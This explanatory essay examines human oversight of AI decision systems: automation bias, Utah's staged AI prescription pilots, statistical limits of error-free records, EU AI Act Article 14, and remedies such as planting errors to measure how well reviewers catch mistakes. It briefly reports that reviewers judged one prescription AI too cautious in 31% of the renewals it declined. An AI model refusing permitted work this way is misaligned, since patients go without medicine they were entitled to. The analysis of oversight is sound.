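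Errors may also be harder to catch when they share a cause. Suppose an update makes the AI misread a new form, so that it gets one claim in five wrong. If each error gave an official a separate chance to notice the problem, one who catches 60% of errors would find it after about 8 claims on average, and one who catches 20% would find it after about 25. Either would be quick enough to limit the damage. But if the AI's reading of the form looks plausible, an official may accept 200 of these errors for the same reason.

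Reviewers can lose skill as well as interest, so paying attention again may not be enough. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found these growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

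### Utah's staged handover

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce human review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 5 October that the state had allowed the company Nolla Health to let an AI write new prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with an app, and the AI chooses from preapproved creams and other topical treatments.

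ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's plan for reviewing the AI's prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review each prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates to a clinician.

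Accounts of the later stages differ. Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe the final checks as weekly samples, but under the plan quoted by ABC News, a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients.

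These stages cover most of the ways of ceding control. At first the AI only gives advice. By the last stage it nearly has decision authority, because most patients will use a prescription that no physician ever sees.

How much would a perfect record at the end of the second stage prove? If the AI's true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

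$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%, or one error in 167 prescriptions. For the first 100 patients alone, the bound is about 3%.

These bounds assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, about 120 of every 10,000 people using the app could get a wrong prescription. A second physician helps only if the two tend to miss different errors, which is less likely when both start from the same AI proposal.

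The cases may not be independent or varied enough either. If only 25 of the 500 patients had dark skin, the error rate for such patients could be as high as about 12% by the same rule. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes the programme will eventually include patients from the age of 13. A perfect record with adults would be weak evidence about these younger patients.

### What counts as agreement

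According to ABC News, the company in Utah's pilot can move to the next stage if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, no patient has a serious adverse event and the state approves in writing. Disagreement isn't always error, since two good dermatologists may prefer different creams. 100 cases are also too few to measure agreement precisely. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases.

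Physicians may also agree with the AI partly because they see its prescription before giving their opinion. A better test would have some physicians prescribe from the same photographs and answers without seeing the AI's choice, and then compare their prescriptions with the AI's.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the rate at which physicians agreed with an AI depended on how agreement was counted. The AI, from the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. The figure was 97% if renewals that either physician found appropriate are counted.

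The AI would therefore miss a 95% target on the first count but meet it on the second. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first hadn't accepted, so this review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. It would have been fairer to have the second physician also review a sample of the accepted renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

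The same reviewers thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust it to approve more. That may well be right for patients who need their medicine. But the old agreement figures would then be for a different version of the system, and reviewers would need to measure agreement again.

Doctronic's plan includes more review than Nolla's. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the AI's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The extra review makes sense because wrongly renewing a heart or psychiatric drug can do far more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream. Even so, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the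 state's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the programme. The board had learned about it from the news, whereas the state involved board members in the acne pilot beforehand.

### Noticing when the AI gets worse

Once Nolla's pilot reaches its last stage, reviewers' main job is to notice if the AI gets worse. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them. If its error rate rose to 3%, about 30 patients a month would get a wrong prescription. If physicians caught half the errors in the prescriptions they checked, they would find an average of 1.5 a month, but in about 22% of months they would find none.

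Patients provide another check. They answer questions every week, and a clinician takes over if they aren't improving. This should catch treatments that don't work, as long as patients keep using the app, but not cases where a cheaper or milder cream would have worked equally well.

Utah's contract with Nolla also gives the company a reason to look for errors. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. But Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, and the company needs good results to expand. The results would be more convincing if physicians with no stake in the company reviewed some of the sample.

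Setting the conditions for each stage in advance is a good idea because it makes the decision to loosen control depend on evidence instead of on how comfortable everyone has become. A company could also commit in advance to tightening control, for example by approving every prescription again after a major update or after physicians find a certain number of errors in a month's sample.

### What Article 14 requires

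The European Union's main legal requirement for keeping humans in control of AI is Article 14 of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, medicine and access to public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign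 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026 under the original law, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

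European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Baumann and colleagues point out that the law itself describes oversight only at a high level. Because the law presumes that companies following the standards comply with it, the standards will do much to define what effective oversight means in practice. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

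The clause on automation bias is welcome, but knowing about the bias offers little protection, as the results from Skitka's students and the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggest. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. The benefits official could understand her AI, know about automation bias and have full authority to overrule the system, and still miss 80% of its mistakes.

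### Whether required oversight legitimises bad systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

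In the example, if a claimant complained that a machine had refused her benefits, the office could truthfully reply that an official had reviewed the decision. It probably would not add that the official catches one error in five. If the refusal later turned out to be a serious mistake, the office could blame the official for missing it instead of asking why it had bought the AI.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. A government agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it.

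One reply is that people can do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it and protecting the dignity of the person affected. An official who rarely catches the AI's errors could still listen to a claimant whose circumstances don't fit the form, but an official with 1,000 claims to approve each month has no time to do that. So this reply supports giving people a specific job and enough time to do it, but gives little support to a general rule that a human must sign off each decision.

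Another reply is that human overseers can have overseers too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes designing institutions on that assumption, much as democracies use measures such as fixed terms, collective decisions and transparency to limit the power of officials they don't fully trust.

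Green's argument also works less well where the existing human process is bad. If officials take six weeks to decide a claim and get many wrong, requiring years of evidence before any AI can help them also harms people. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is truer of some tasks than others. In the cockpit study, students with the aid made fewer errors overall than those without it, while the doctors judging videos of the gullet would have done better to accept every AI diagnosis.

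An office that requires human review but never measures it can't tell whether the review is useful or a formality. It can find out by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Many attempts to reduce overreliance have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

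Deciding before seeing the AI's answer therefore seems to make people more attached to their own answer, but not necessarily better at judging the AI's. It is most useful when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, or when the AI's errors would be obvious to someone who had thought about the case. It also means doing the work twice, which may remove much of the reason for using an AI. A compromise is to have reviewers decide first in a random fraction of cases, which would keep them in practice and show how often their answers differ from the AI's.

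Other designs make people stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an office that introduced such designs would probably face pressure to remove them. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the reviewers who most need these designs might benefit least from them.

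Explanations alone are a less promising remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Letting people make small changes to a forecast has the same weakness.

It seems more useful to tell people where the AI tends to fail than to give them a single accuracy figure. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, and some read descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better. A benefits AI that is right 99% of the time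 overall might be right only 80% of the time about self-employed claimants, and an official who knew this could spend her time on their cases.

But someone first has to find these weak spots, and update the descriptions whenever the AI changes. Reviewers also need to be able to do better than the AI where it is weak, because knowing that it is probably wrong doesn't help much if they have no better answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing people the AI's confidence in each answer helped them trust it when it deserved trust, but that this alone didn't improve their decisions.

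### Planting errors and measuring deference

Airports have long dealt with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This keeps screeners used to finding weapons and shows how many they miss. A 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues supports the idea. Several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped, even when people went back to searching for rare targets without feedback.

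Training with an unreliable machine can also help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. With so few participants, the study can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

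Planted errors would also let the benefits office measure, rather than guess, what share of the AI's errors its official catches. Suppose the office secretly adds 20 wrong decisions to a month's claims and she catches 12. Her catch rate is probably around 60%, although with only 20 tests it could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she also caught 6 real errors that month, the AI probably made about 10. In Utah, planting flawed prescriptions among the cases for review would similarly show what share of errors reviewers catch.

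Planting errors takes up reviewers' time and may make them resent the tests, and the office must make sure that no fake decision reaches a claimant. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. If the office plants wrong dates and the AI's real mistakes are subtle misreadings of the law, the official could score 90% on the tests and still miss nearly every real error.

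Offices that don't plant errors can still record how often reviewers overrule the AI and whether they were right to. For that, someone has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of cases. A target for overruling would do more harm than good, because a reviewer who had to reject 5% of decisions could meet it by rejecting good ones.

It is hard to say how well these remedies would work in a real office, partly because many studies give participants little reason to care. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. In 41 of them, the published descriptions mentioned a base payment but no bonus. The film experiments suggest incentives matter, since even a few cents at stake restored some "I don't know" answers. A doctor who could lose her licence has much stronger reasons to check the AI than an online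 worker on a flat fee, but she also has less time to do it because more patients are waiting.

Reviewers could also check fewer cases more carefully. The benefits official now spends five minutes on each of 1,000 claims and catches 20% of the errors. Suppose she spent 25 minutes on each of the 200 claims where a mistake would do the most harm, and again caught 60% of the errors there. If both of the AI's severe errors were among those claims, the number of severe errors reaching claimants would fall from 1.6 a month to 0.8. Her hours would stay the same, and at most one or two more minor errors would get through each month. This depends on the office knowing in advance which claims could lead to severe errors, so she would still need to check a random sample of the others.
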